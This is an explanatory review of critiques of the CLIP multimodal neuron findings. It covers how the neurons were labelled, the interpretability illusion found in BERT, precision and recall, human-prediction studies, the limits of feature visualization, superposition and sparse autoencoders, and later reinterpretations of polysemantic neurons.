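# Critiques and limits of the CLIP multimodal neuron findings

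## What the CLIP study found and the research program behind it

CLIP is an image-recognition model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. Like any neural network, it consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number, its activation, for a given input. Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that single neurons in CLIP respond to one subject whether it appears in a photograph, in a drawing or as a written word. They called these multimodal neurons, and their lead example was one that responds to Spider-Man.

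The result matters for interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks reach their outputs. If one neuron stands for one concept, a person can learn part of what a model picked up in training by examining its neurons. Later researchers have disputed that inference on several grounds. The examples used to label a neuron may mislead, a neuron may represent several concepts, and a label for what activates a neuron may not describe what the neuron does in the network.

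### How CLIP works

CLIP has an image side, which turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and a text side, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images with their captions. At each step the model scores every image in a batch against every caption in it, and training adjusts the weights so that true pairs score high and mismatched pairs score low. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

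$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

Here *I* is the image, *t* is the caption, and the two *M*s are the outputs of the two sides. To classify a picture, a user writes candidate captions ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the one with the highest score.

The image side of the models in the 2021 study is a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position of a coarse grid over the image. The output of one filter over the whole grid is a channel, and a "neuron" in the study is one channel of the last convolutional layer. Goh and colleagues looked at four CLIP models but mainly at the mid-sized RN50-x4, partly because they had trouble getting one of their tools to work on the largest models. RN50-x4 has about 2,560 of these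 neurons. They are one step from the image side's output, since only an attention layer follows them, merging the grid positions into the vector that is compared with captions.

When such a neuron "responds to text", it is responding to words that appear in an image. CLIP's image encoder processes those words as pixels, and its text encoder is not involved.

### How the neurons got their labels

Goh and colleagues relied on three sources of evidence. Dataset examples are the real images that activate a neuron most strongly. Feature visualization starts from an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to raise the neuron's activation, producing a synthetic picture of what drives the neuron. To test responses to written words, they rendered English words as images and noted which ones activated each neuron most. After looking at hundreds of stimuli for a neuron, people chose its label.

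Feature visualization has a known weakness with neurons that respond to several quite different kinds of image: it either blends them into nonsense or shows only one. The team therefore developed a version that steers the synthetic image toward a theme such as faces, logos or text. They trained a simple classifier, with weights *w*, to tell images of the theme from ordinary images on the basis of a lower layer's activations *g(x)*. Then they searched for the image *x* that maximizes

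$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where *f* is the rest of the computation up to the neuron. The added term rewards lower-layer activity that both belongs to the theme and pushes the neuron up. This is how one neuron can have a "face" picture and a "text" picture side by side. The researcher picks the theme, though, so the existence of a face picture is weak evidence that faces matter much to that neuron on ordinary images.

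### Spider-Man, and the neurons around him

The Spider-Man neuron is unit 244 of RN50-x4. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh, two of the authors, came across the original Spider-Man neuron while looking through dataset examples. The unit fires for photographs of people in Spider-Man costume, comics and drawings of the character, spider-themed icons and the written word "spider". It also fires for heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. The article contrasts this unit with a person-detecting neuron from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. That neuron fires for photographed faces but hardly at all for drawn faces or text.

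Unit 244, the "Spider-Man" neuron, also responds to real spiders. Its label is therefore a choice, since "spider" would cover the animal, the icons and the word at least as well.

The authors sorted the neurons into some fifteen families, from art styles to holidays, and most of the 50 neurons they checked by hand seemed interpretable to them. They studied three families closely:

- Person neurons respond to one public figure, as with a Jesus neuron that fires for crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name.
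- Emotion neurons respond to a feeling in any form, so that the happiness neuron fires for smiles and for the word "joy".
- Region neurons respond to a place's city names, architecture, clothing and most common faces, and often to its area on an unlabeled world map.

The article takes its framing from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In one patient, a unit fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the letters of her name. It did not fire for pictures of Catwoman without her. Of the 993 units the team recorded (some of them small groups of cells), 132 responded to at least one picture, only 51 responded consistently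 to varied pictures of the same person, animal or thing, and only 8 responded selectively to both a person and that person's name.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to conclude that one neuron codes for one thing. Some of their units fired for two people. The patients also saw only about ninety pictures per session, a tiny part of what anyone can recognize. If each cell responded to only one thing, ninety pictures would almost never have included it. Effective pictures were easy to find, which suggests that each cell also responds to other things.

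In its summary of the CLIP work, OpenAI called the neurons a clue to a possible mechanism common to synthetic and natural vision. That goes too far, because the resemblance is only in response profiles, and CLIP's training explains it without any appeal to brains. The image encoder is trained to match images with captions, so we should expect it to respond similarly to a photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him and his written name. Goh and colleagues similarly describe these abstract features as a natural result of aligning vision with text.

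The article reports that the vast majority of people CLIP can recognize have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons instead. For example, a Donald Trump neuron also fires for Mike Pence, though more weakly, and so helps represent him. Neurons generally respond to related things as well. Michelle Obama activates the Barack Obama neuron, and pictures of breakfast activate a neuron for morning. Some neurons respond to concepts that are only superficially related. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighborhood, but OpenAI found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a simple combination of "California" and "city" that represents it.

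For these reasons the authors avoided the term "concept neuron", which neuroscientists sometimes use, fearing it would lead people to overinterpret the units. They preferred to think of each unit as a visual version of a topic feature. In word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, a topic feature is a component that is high for all the words on some subject. In this sense, a Spider-Man neuron detects the topic of Spider-Man and responds most strongly to the character himself.

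### The circuits program

A year earlier, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had laid out the program to which the CLIP study belongs. The essay's six authors, who all later worked on the CLIP article, proposed to study networks as a biologist studies cells, by examining individual neurons and even individual weights. The journal Distill hosted a series of short articles that applied this plan to InceptionV1, to see what would happen if people went through its roughly 10,000 neurons one by one.

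The essay makes three claims, which Olah and colleagues call speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study these rigorously too. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation.
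3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality claim, for which the authors had only anecdotal evidence.

The first claim does not equate features with neurons. The authors often found that a feature was a single neuron, but they already knew of neurons that respond to unrelated things and expected these to be a major obstacle. Much of the field later switched from studying neurons to studying features that a second network extracts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for that switch.

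Olah and colleagues used the curve detectors of InceptionV1, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, as an example of a well-supported feature. They gave seven kinds of evidence for these detectors, which make a useful checklist for assessing the CLIP neurons.

| Kind of evidence | Curve detectors | CLIP's multimodal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Synthetic images show curves | Yes, for every neuron in RN50-x4 |
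| Dataset examples | Strongest real images contain curves at the right angle | Yes, for every neuron in RN50-x4 |
| Synthetic examples | Neurons fire for computer-drawn curves and not for straight lines or corners | Partly: words rendered as images |
| Joint tuning | As a curve rotates, one neuron falls silent and the next starts firing | No clear equivalent |
| Implementation | The incoming weights spell out a curve-detecting algorithm | No |
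| Use | Later neurons for circles and spirals draw on the curve detectors | Partly: the last step to the output |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand behave much like the originals | No |

Olah and colleagues acknowledge in the essay that, even with the full set of evidence, a curve detector might still fire for something else on rare occasions. But they thought that feature visualization and dataset examples together already made quite a strong argument. Feature visualization shows what causes the neuron to fire, and dataset examples show what activates it in practice, including whether it responds to a second kind of stimulus. The CLIP labels rely heavily on that judgment.

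In the essay, Olah and colleagues had promised both deep studies of single features and broad overviews. The CLIP article is mostly an overview, covering thousands of neurons but including almost nothing about how earlier layers compute them. This is a little surprising, because they had expected circuit evidence to stay easy to gather for abstract features, while synthetic tests become laborious.

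What Goh and colleagues did trace is the short path from the neurons to the output. In one experiment they fitted a classifier for ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, that could use only about three neurons per class, and they read its weights. Two bird neurons counted toward bald eagle, magpie and jay, for example. In another they simplified the last step of CLIP by ignoring where things are in the picture. Apart from normalization, the score then reduces to

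$$x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}$$

with the neurons' activations on the left, the caption's vector on the right and a fixed matrix *W* between them. For any caption, *W* times the caption's vector lists how much each neuron helps or hurts the match. For "I feel jealous" the main contributors are a neuron for success and one for grumpiness, and for boredom they are relaxation and grumpiness. The authors tidied these lists by hand. They also checked them: they fed in a blank image, raised the top neuron's activation artificially, and confirmed that the score of the matching emotion word went up. That intervention is the best causal evidence in the article, and it concerns emotion neurons.

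*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traced longer paths in CLIP models whose image side is a transformer, a newer architecture. It followed the recognition of concepts such as "angry" in simple icons backward through the layers. Colors and shapes dominate the early layers, object-like features such as fire come next, and the abstract concept comes last. Icons that spell out the word take a separate route, from shapes to text. If unit 244 works similarly, a drawing of Spider-Man and the word "spider" reach it along different paths, which two lists of strong examples could not show. However, the method labels a feature in a given icon only with things that another AI model has marked as present there, so a feature with several meanings looks more specific than it is.

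The choice of unit to trace matters a great deal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared circuits of raw neurons with circuits of extracted features, measuring how much of the model's output each recovers on its own. In CLIP's transformer, the best neuron circuits scored 32 percent, randomly picked neurons 25 percent, and feature circuits 82 percent. In a transformer trained on ordinary class labels, neuron circuits scored 61 percent. These figures do not apply directly to the ResNets of 2021, which the paper treats as having cleaner neurons, but they make it risky to assume that readable neurons form readable circuits.

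The evidence for universality is mixed. The 2025 work also found curve detectors in a transformer, which extends the anecdotal evidence to an architecture the essay did not cover. Among more abstract features, Goh and colleagues found a Trump neuron and an Australia neuron in every CLIP model they examined, but a UK neuron in only some. They think chance partly determines which people and places have a neuron.

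### Four meanings of "a Spider-Man neuron"

The phrase can express four claims. They are logically separate, and the 2021 evidence supports them to very different degrees.

1. The neuron fires for Spider-Man. Photographs, drawings and related text all activate unit 244, and the dataset examples and synthetic images bear this out about as directly as anyone could ask.

2. The neuron fires only for Spider-Man. Spiders already refute the strict version. A looser version, that everything that activates the unit has to do with spiders or the hero, requires a look at weak and middling activations and at other collections of images. The strongest examples alone cannot establish it.

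3. The network uses the neuron to recognize Spider-Man. This concerns what the neuron contributes to the output, which can differ from what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, build their study of language models on that distinction. For CLIP, Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, examined the same last convolutional layer in a larger ResNet, RN50x16. The attention step after that layer has many parallel parts, or heads, and they split each neuron's contribution among them. A butterfly neuron turned out to contribute something closer to "butterfly clothing" through one head. When they forced every neuron's contribution to lie along a single direction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7 to 66.9 percent; when they did the same for each pairing of a neuron with a head,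 it did not fall at all. A neuron with one good label can thus feed several different things into the output.

4. The concept of Spider-Man resides in that neuron alone. If so, ablation of unit 244, meaning the removal of its contribution, should leave CLIP unable to recognize him. Goh and colleagues never claim this, and their ImageNet experiment counts against it as a general rule. With about three neurons per class, the right answer was among the classifier's top five guesses only 56.4 percent of the time, a poor score by modern standards, so much of what CLIP can tell about a class must lie outside its few best neurons.

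## What a neuron's strongest examples can and cannot show

The case for calling unit 244 a Spider-Man neuron starts with the images that activate it most. They share a theme, so the unit seems to detect that theme. For this inference to hold, four things have to be true:

1. The theme is really there. Some viewers would find a pattern in any ten pictures.
2. The theme is what raises the activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its strongest images would mostly show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether feathers, beaks or blue sky made it fire.
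3. Weaker activations have the same cause as strong ones.
4. The neuron fires for most images that contain the theme, and not just for a few striking ones.

A list of top images is direct evidence only that a theme exists, and even that requires a comparison with images picked at random.

### The illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found clear themes that disappeared when they changed the data. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, puts a special marker in front of each sentence. Its final layer produces 768 numbers for that marker, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. The team treated each number as a neuron and fed the model 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

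Among the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of a song. Among the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who looked at only one collection could have found a convincing label for the neuron that didn't fit the other two.

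To see how common this was, the team made sets of ten sentences. Each set held either the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction (a random weighted combination of the 768 numbers), or sentences picked at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not which of the three kinds of set they were reading.

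| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences had far more in common than random ones, so the annotators were not simply imagining the patterns. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, and random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons.

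Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the collections are narrow. Each occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences farthest along any given direction differ in kind from one collection to another. Second, similar sentences lie close together. If one scores high on a neuron, its neighbors tend to as well, so the top ten share a subject whether or not the neuron represents it. Third, annotators make errors. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. The illusion persisted even when the team excluded the most unusual 1 percent of Quora sentences, which had supplied 48 percent of that collection's top activations.

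They then distinguish three kinds of concept. A global concept has a direction that works from any starting point, so that moving along it always leads to more sentences about math, for example. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only within the region of one dataset. A local concept is a cluster with no direction. All three can produce a list of top examples with an obvious theme.

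BERT has some global directions. Within a single collection, in 23 to 30 percent of word–neuron pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. The pattern held across all four collections for only 1.9 percent of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. Many of the words were common ones, such as "can", "is" and "that", which would make uninformative labels.

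### How far this carries over to CLIP

Bolukbasi and colleagues left images to future work, and there are reasons to expect CLIP to do better. The BERT units are coordinates of a summary vector, and nothing in the results distinguishes them from other directions. In CLIP's last convolutional layer, the network sets each channel's negative values to zero separately, which gives individual channels a special status. Goh and colleagues found neurons easier to interpret than random directions, but they describe this as their qualitative experience and give no counts, so CLIP has no equivalent of the table above.

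A better defense is that the CLIP labels already rest on several kinds of data. CLIP's unit 244 responds to the same theme in photographs, comics and images of words. It therefore passes roughly the test that the BERT neurons failed, such as neuron 221, whose apparent meaning changed from one dataset to the next.

The CLIP article's examples are selected, so readers mostly see neurons for which the test came out well. In their overview, the team illustrated each neuron with the synthetic image that showed it best, and they describe one set of matching captions for emotion neurons as cherry-picked from 28. These examples show that such neurons exist, but they are poor evidence about the other two thousand or so.

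### Weaker activations: the Trump and Africa neurons

The CLIP team knew that the strongest examples were not enough, and for a few neurons they examined the full range of activations. They divided this range into equal bands and drew the same number of images for each band from held-out data of the kind CLIP trained on. Very strong activations are so rare that filling the top bands meant searching through millions of images. Cammarata then sorted the images, more than 1,500 in all, into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron.

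The plot for the Trump neuron used about 650 images. Over 90 percent of those with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Pictures related to black and gay rights pushed the activation well below zero, which no list of top images could have shown. The sample included only four of these pictures, so the team took twenty more from an image search, and these had the same effect.

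This is good evidence, much better than a gallery. Hiding the activations kept Cammarata from fitting the categories to them image by image. But he still knew which neuron the images belonged to, and the team chose the categories with a hypothesis in mind. Trump is also a favorable case, because he is the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model.

Across more than 400 labeled images, the Africa neuron's strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. A label based on the top images would therefore miss what usually activates this neuron. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" suggests that a person's appearance is weak evidence about a region but is present in every picture of people, while a flag is strong evidence but rare. If so, the single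 label "this part of Africa" could cover both the strong and medium activations.

It is unclear which part of Africa the neuron represents. The article calls it the East Africa neuron, but the country name it responds to most strongly is Ghana, which is in West Africa. The article acknowledges that its authors lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate how the model's three Africa neurons differ.

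### Precision without recall

Even a full-range plot leaves out something important. Precision is the share of images above some activation threshold that really show Trump. Recall is the share of all Trump images that get above the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection has a million images, of which 1,000 show Trump. The threshold lets through 100 images, and 90 of them show him. Then

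$$\text{precision}=\frac{90}{100}=90\%\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{90}{1000}=9\%$$

The neuron looks like an excellent Trump detector but misses 910 of the 1,000 Trump images. These misses are nearly impossible to see in the plot because they are among the 999,900 images below the threshold. Fewer than one in a thousand of those images shows Trump, so a sample of a hundred would probably contain none. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their plots show precision but not recall.

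They partly made up for this by starting from chosen people instead of from the neuron's strongest examples. They searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches and measured how strongly each person's photographs activated the neuron. Trump's activated it most. But the team had removed photographs without a clear view of the face, so the test does not cover Trump in a crowd or on a television in the background.

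A single number can capture both kinds of error. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, propose the correlation, over all images, between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labeled concept:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here *a* is the activation on image *i*, *c* records whether the concept is present, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. In the invented example, if the neuron counts as simply on or off, the correlation is only about 0.28. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the word "recall" for what the CLIP team calls precision, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

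Having people label every image for one neuron and one label would cost about $600. By choosing the most informative images and correcting for raters' mistakes, the team cut the cost of its whole study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. At that price, it would be feasible to check many of CLIP's labels this way.

### Fifty neurons judged by hand

The CLIP article gives one estimate that does not depend on picking good examples. Of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, 76 percent were judged interpretable, 18 percent polysemantic (responding to unrelated things, each understandable) and 6 percent unclear. The article gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 64 to 88 percent for the interpretable share.

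That interval covers only the sampling error from choosing 50 neurons. It does not account for errors of judgment by the authors, who judged the neurons themselves, using the same materials as for the rest of the survey. The article mentions no independent raters and no comparison with random directions. In BERT, annotators saw patterns in 80 percent of neuron sets, but this meant very little once they had also looked at random directions. The 76 percent is best read as the share of neurons whose strongest examples made sense to the people who had discovered them.

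### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

If a person understands a neuron, they should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by showing participants reference images for a unit and asking which of two new images activated it more. With synthetic reference images, participants were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With natural images they were more accurate, faster and more confident, for both hand-picked and randomly chosen units.

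Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to nine vision models, including two CLIP models trained on 400 million images from LAION, an open dataset. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units. With natural reference images, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model, and CLIP's much larger training set gave it no real advantage overall.

In this version, the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50, the team then made the task slightly harder by taking the new images from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic reference images it dropped almost to chance.

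A neuron for a rare subject such as Spider-Man should fail the harder test even if its label is right. If Spider-Man appears in one image out of ten thousand, an image at the 99th percentile almost certainly does not show him, and pictures of him will not help anyone predict the neuron's response to it. The drop therefore does not refute labels for the very strongest activations, but it does show that people who have seen those examples understand little about the neuron's behavior on nearly all other images. Zimmermann and colleagues add that activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the strongest activations and slightly weaker ones should have similar causes. They show this only for fifteen units of GoogLeNet, the model that the circuits program calls InceptionV1.

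In both CLIP models, units in later layers were clearly easier to predict than units in earlier layers. This trend was much weaker in the same architectures trained on less data. The CLIP study by Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer, so the average of 80 percent may understate how predictable its neurons are.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the human participants with a model of image similarity. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual units, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. This let them score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. The most interpretable model was GoogLeNet, and much of the early confidence in reading neurons came from studying it.

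Some automated scores are less dependable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examined features that a second network extracts from vision models. The standard measures of interpretability did not agree with one another or with a score that the team had checked against human judgments.

### Feature visualization as a second opinion

The CLIP labels also rely on synthetic images, which are supposed to separate what causes a neuron to fire from what accompanies it. In the feather example, the synthetic image should contain feathers and no sky. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. Synthetic images helped people predict the change, but no more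 than strongly activating photographs did.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered InceptionV1 so that a unit responded to feathers in real photographs while its synthetic image showed a donut. They did this by adding a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, which barely changed the model's accuracy. Their demonstration shows that a unit's synthetic image can be completely unrelated to its ordinary behavior, though nobody suspects OpenAI of altering CLIP in this way.

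They then looked for a milder form of this in the unaltered network. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs do. Through the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were only about as similar to those of cat photographs as the activations for pictures of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. CLIP's multimodal neurons are near the end of the network, so their synthetic images may still reflect the right high-level content, but they are weak evidence about how the network computes it.

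Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit. Let Φ(*f*) stand for the images that activate a unit *f* most and least, together with the activations they produce, and let *D* be any rule for predicting the unit's other responses from that information. Then for every *f* there is another possible unit *f′* with exactly the same Φ, for which

$$\max_x\big|f'(x)-D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big|\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}\big)$$

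In the worst case over all the functions a network could compute, predicting a neuron's response from its extremes is no more accurate than always guessing the midpoint of its range. Trained neurons may be far more predictable, but checking this takes evidence beyond the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

Newer methods produce more natural pictures. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) guide the process with statistics from real images to avoid the artifacts and repetitive patterns of older methods. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a blinded pilot study in which four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of pictures for 100 random features conveyed a shared meaning. The paper's new method scored highest. A high score does not show that the meaning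 is right, since the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT also conveyed a very clear shared meaning.

### The choice of data

The interpretability company Goodfire had argued, in Cammarata's essay and a companion post, that individual neurons in language models are more readable than researchers had assumed. In November 2026, the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replied that their readability depends on the texts used to test them. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate a model's behavior in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text proves little. The post suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), system prompts and patterns that the model must learn on the spot. It also proposes that an explanation of a neuron should predict the model's behavior better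 than just reading the prompt does.

The post contains no experiments, so it does not show that Goodfire's results fail anywhere. Still, neuron 221 makes the worry reasonable, and the same worry applies to CLIP. The images in the Trump and Africa plots came from the same kind of data as CLIP's training set, so the plots do not show whether those labels would also describe how the neurons respond to X-rays, satellite photographs or nonsense words.

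## Whether a neuron stands for one concept or several

Goh and colleagues judged 50 CLIP neurons by hand and called 18 percent of them polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. But what counts as related is partly a matter of opinion, and some CLIP neurons are hard to classify.

The Spider-Man neuron responds to costumes, comics, spider icons and written words. These are all aspects of one subject, and someone who knew the subject could have guessed most of them. Another CLIP neuron is polysemantic in the ordinary sense. It responds to Christmas and to "ass", which have no obvious link, so knowing that it responds to one would not help anyone predict the other.

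A neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip falls between standing for one concept and standing for several. Goh and colleagues called such neurons conjoined because their concepts share one superficial facet, here spelling, and then generalize in different directions. The team had not ruled out coincidence, since any two concepts have many facets that could overlap by chance. If spelling is the link, the neuron should also respond to an image of the word "philharmonic", which would be easy to check.

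### Superposition in the smallest case

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in very small networks. The arrangements of features it describes include a triangle, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

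Take a layer of two neurons, so that its activations are a point in a plane. Three features share the plane as arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the next:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If the features have strengths *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃*, the layer's activations are *h* = *x₁w₁* + *x₂w₂* + *x₃w₃*. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of *h* with that feature's arrow and sets negative results to zero. Each arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and cos 120° = −0.5 with either of the others.

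| Strengths of the three features | Dot products | After the cutoff at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the cutoff removes the overlap completely and the readout is exact. When two are active, both readouts are too low, and the weaker one can drop to zero. When all three are equally active, they cancel out.

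The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each feature appears independently in 1 percent of inputs, about 1 percent of the inputs that contain at least one feature contain more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, that share rises to 57 percent.

Written out neuron by neuron, the activations are

$$h_1=x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3,\qquad h_2=\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\,(x_2-x_3)$$

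Neuron 1 fires most strongly for feature 1, and its top examples would make it look like a detector for that feature alone. But ablating it erases feature 1 and also weakens the readout of the other two features by a quarter. Neuron 2 is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3, so its top examples would not show its response to feature 3. Turning all three arrows by 30 degrees makes neuron 2 respond equally to features 1 and 2, so it looks polysemantic, although the layer stores the same information just as well.

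The orientation is less arbitrary in a real network, because in layers like CLIP's last convolutional layer the cutoff acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of what they saw in simple networks would generalize to real ones.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A network in superposition must have neurons that respond to several features, but a network can also have such neurons without superposition. Two neurons can represent two features along perpendicular directions, without overlap. If those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, but a rotation can give each feature its own neuron. No rotation can do this for three features in two neurons.

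The computation itself may also call for mixtures. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

$$xy=\tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$$

One group of its neurons would then respond to the sum, and so fire when either number is large. An observer who thought only in terms of *x* and *y* would call these neurons polysemantic.

A neuron that seems to stand for several concepts may instead track one property that the observer has no word for. For example, a neuron that tracks entropy might fire both when a gas heats up and when two gases mix. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might conclude that it stands for two unrelated concepts.

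### The case for replacing neurons

If superposition is common, the natural remedy is to look for the arrows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions *dᵢ*, usually many more than there are neurons, and describes each set of activations *a* as a combination of only a few of them. A standard version minimizes

$$\Big\lVert a-\sum_i f_i\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|$$

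where *fᵢ* is the strength of each learned feature. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once. Applied to the triangle, it should find three directions where an inspection of neurons finds two confusing units.

The best support for this approach in CLIP is the 2025 comparison of circuits in its transformer version, where learned features did far better than neurons. Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023 about neurons in language models. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project he had started at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for GPT-2's neurons, found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

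*Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined several kinds of language model and found that even the neurons most salient for one concept consistently respond to others. However, each concept tends to produce its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap between ranges. Knowing these ranges would help someone tell the concepts apart, but labels based on a neuron's top examples would reflect only the concept with the highest range.

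A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder studies only an approximation of the network. If the neurons can be interpreted directly, the autoencoder is unnecessary and may introduce errors.

### The classic evidence, reread

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron came to respond to both by chance.

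Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, which helped make this neuron famous, now thinks the interpretation was wrong. In an October 2026 essay, he argues as a working hypothesis that networks do not pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily and that researchers can study neurons directly.

Cammarata now says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) reports that his team adjusted feature visualization so that the synthetic image had to activate the network along the same paths as real photographs, and also examined what suppresses the neuron. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

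The flames and water jets are good evidence for the "V shape" label, because neither "cat" nor "car" would have predicted them. But "V shape" is broad, and a broad enough label can fit almost any collection of pictures. Showing the neuron plain drawn V's at different angles would test the label, much as computer-drawn curves tested the curve detectors.

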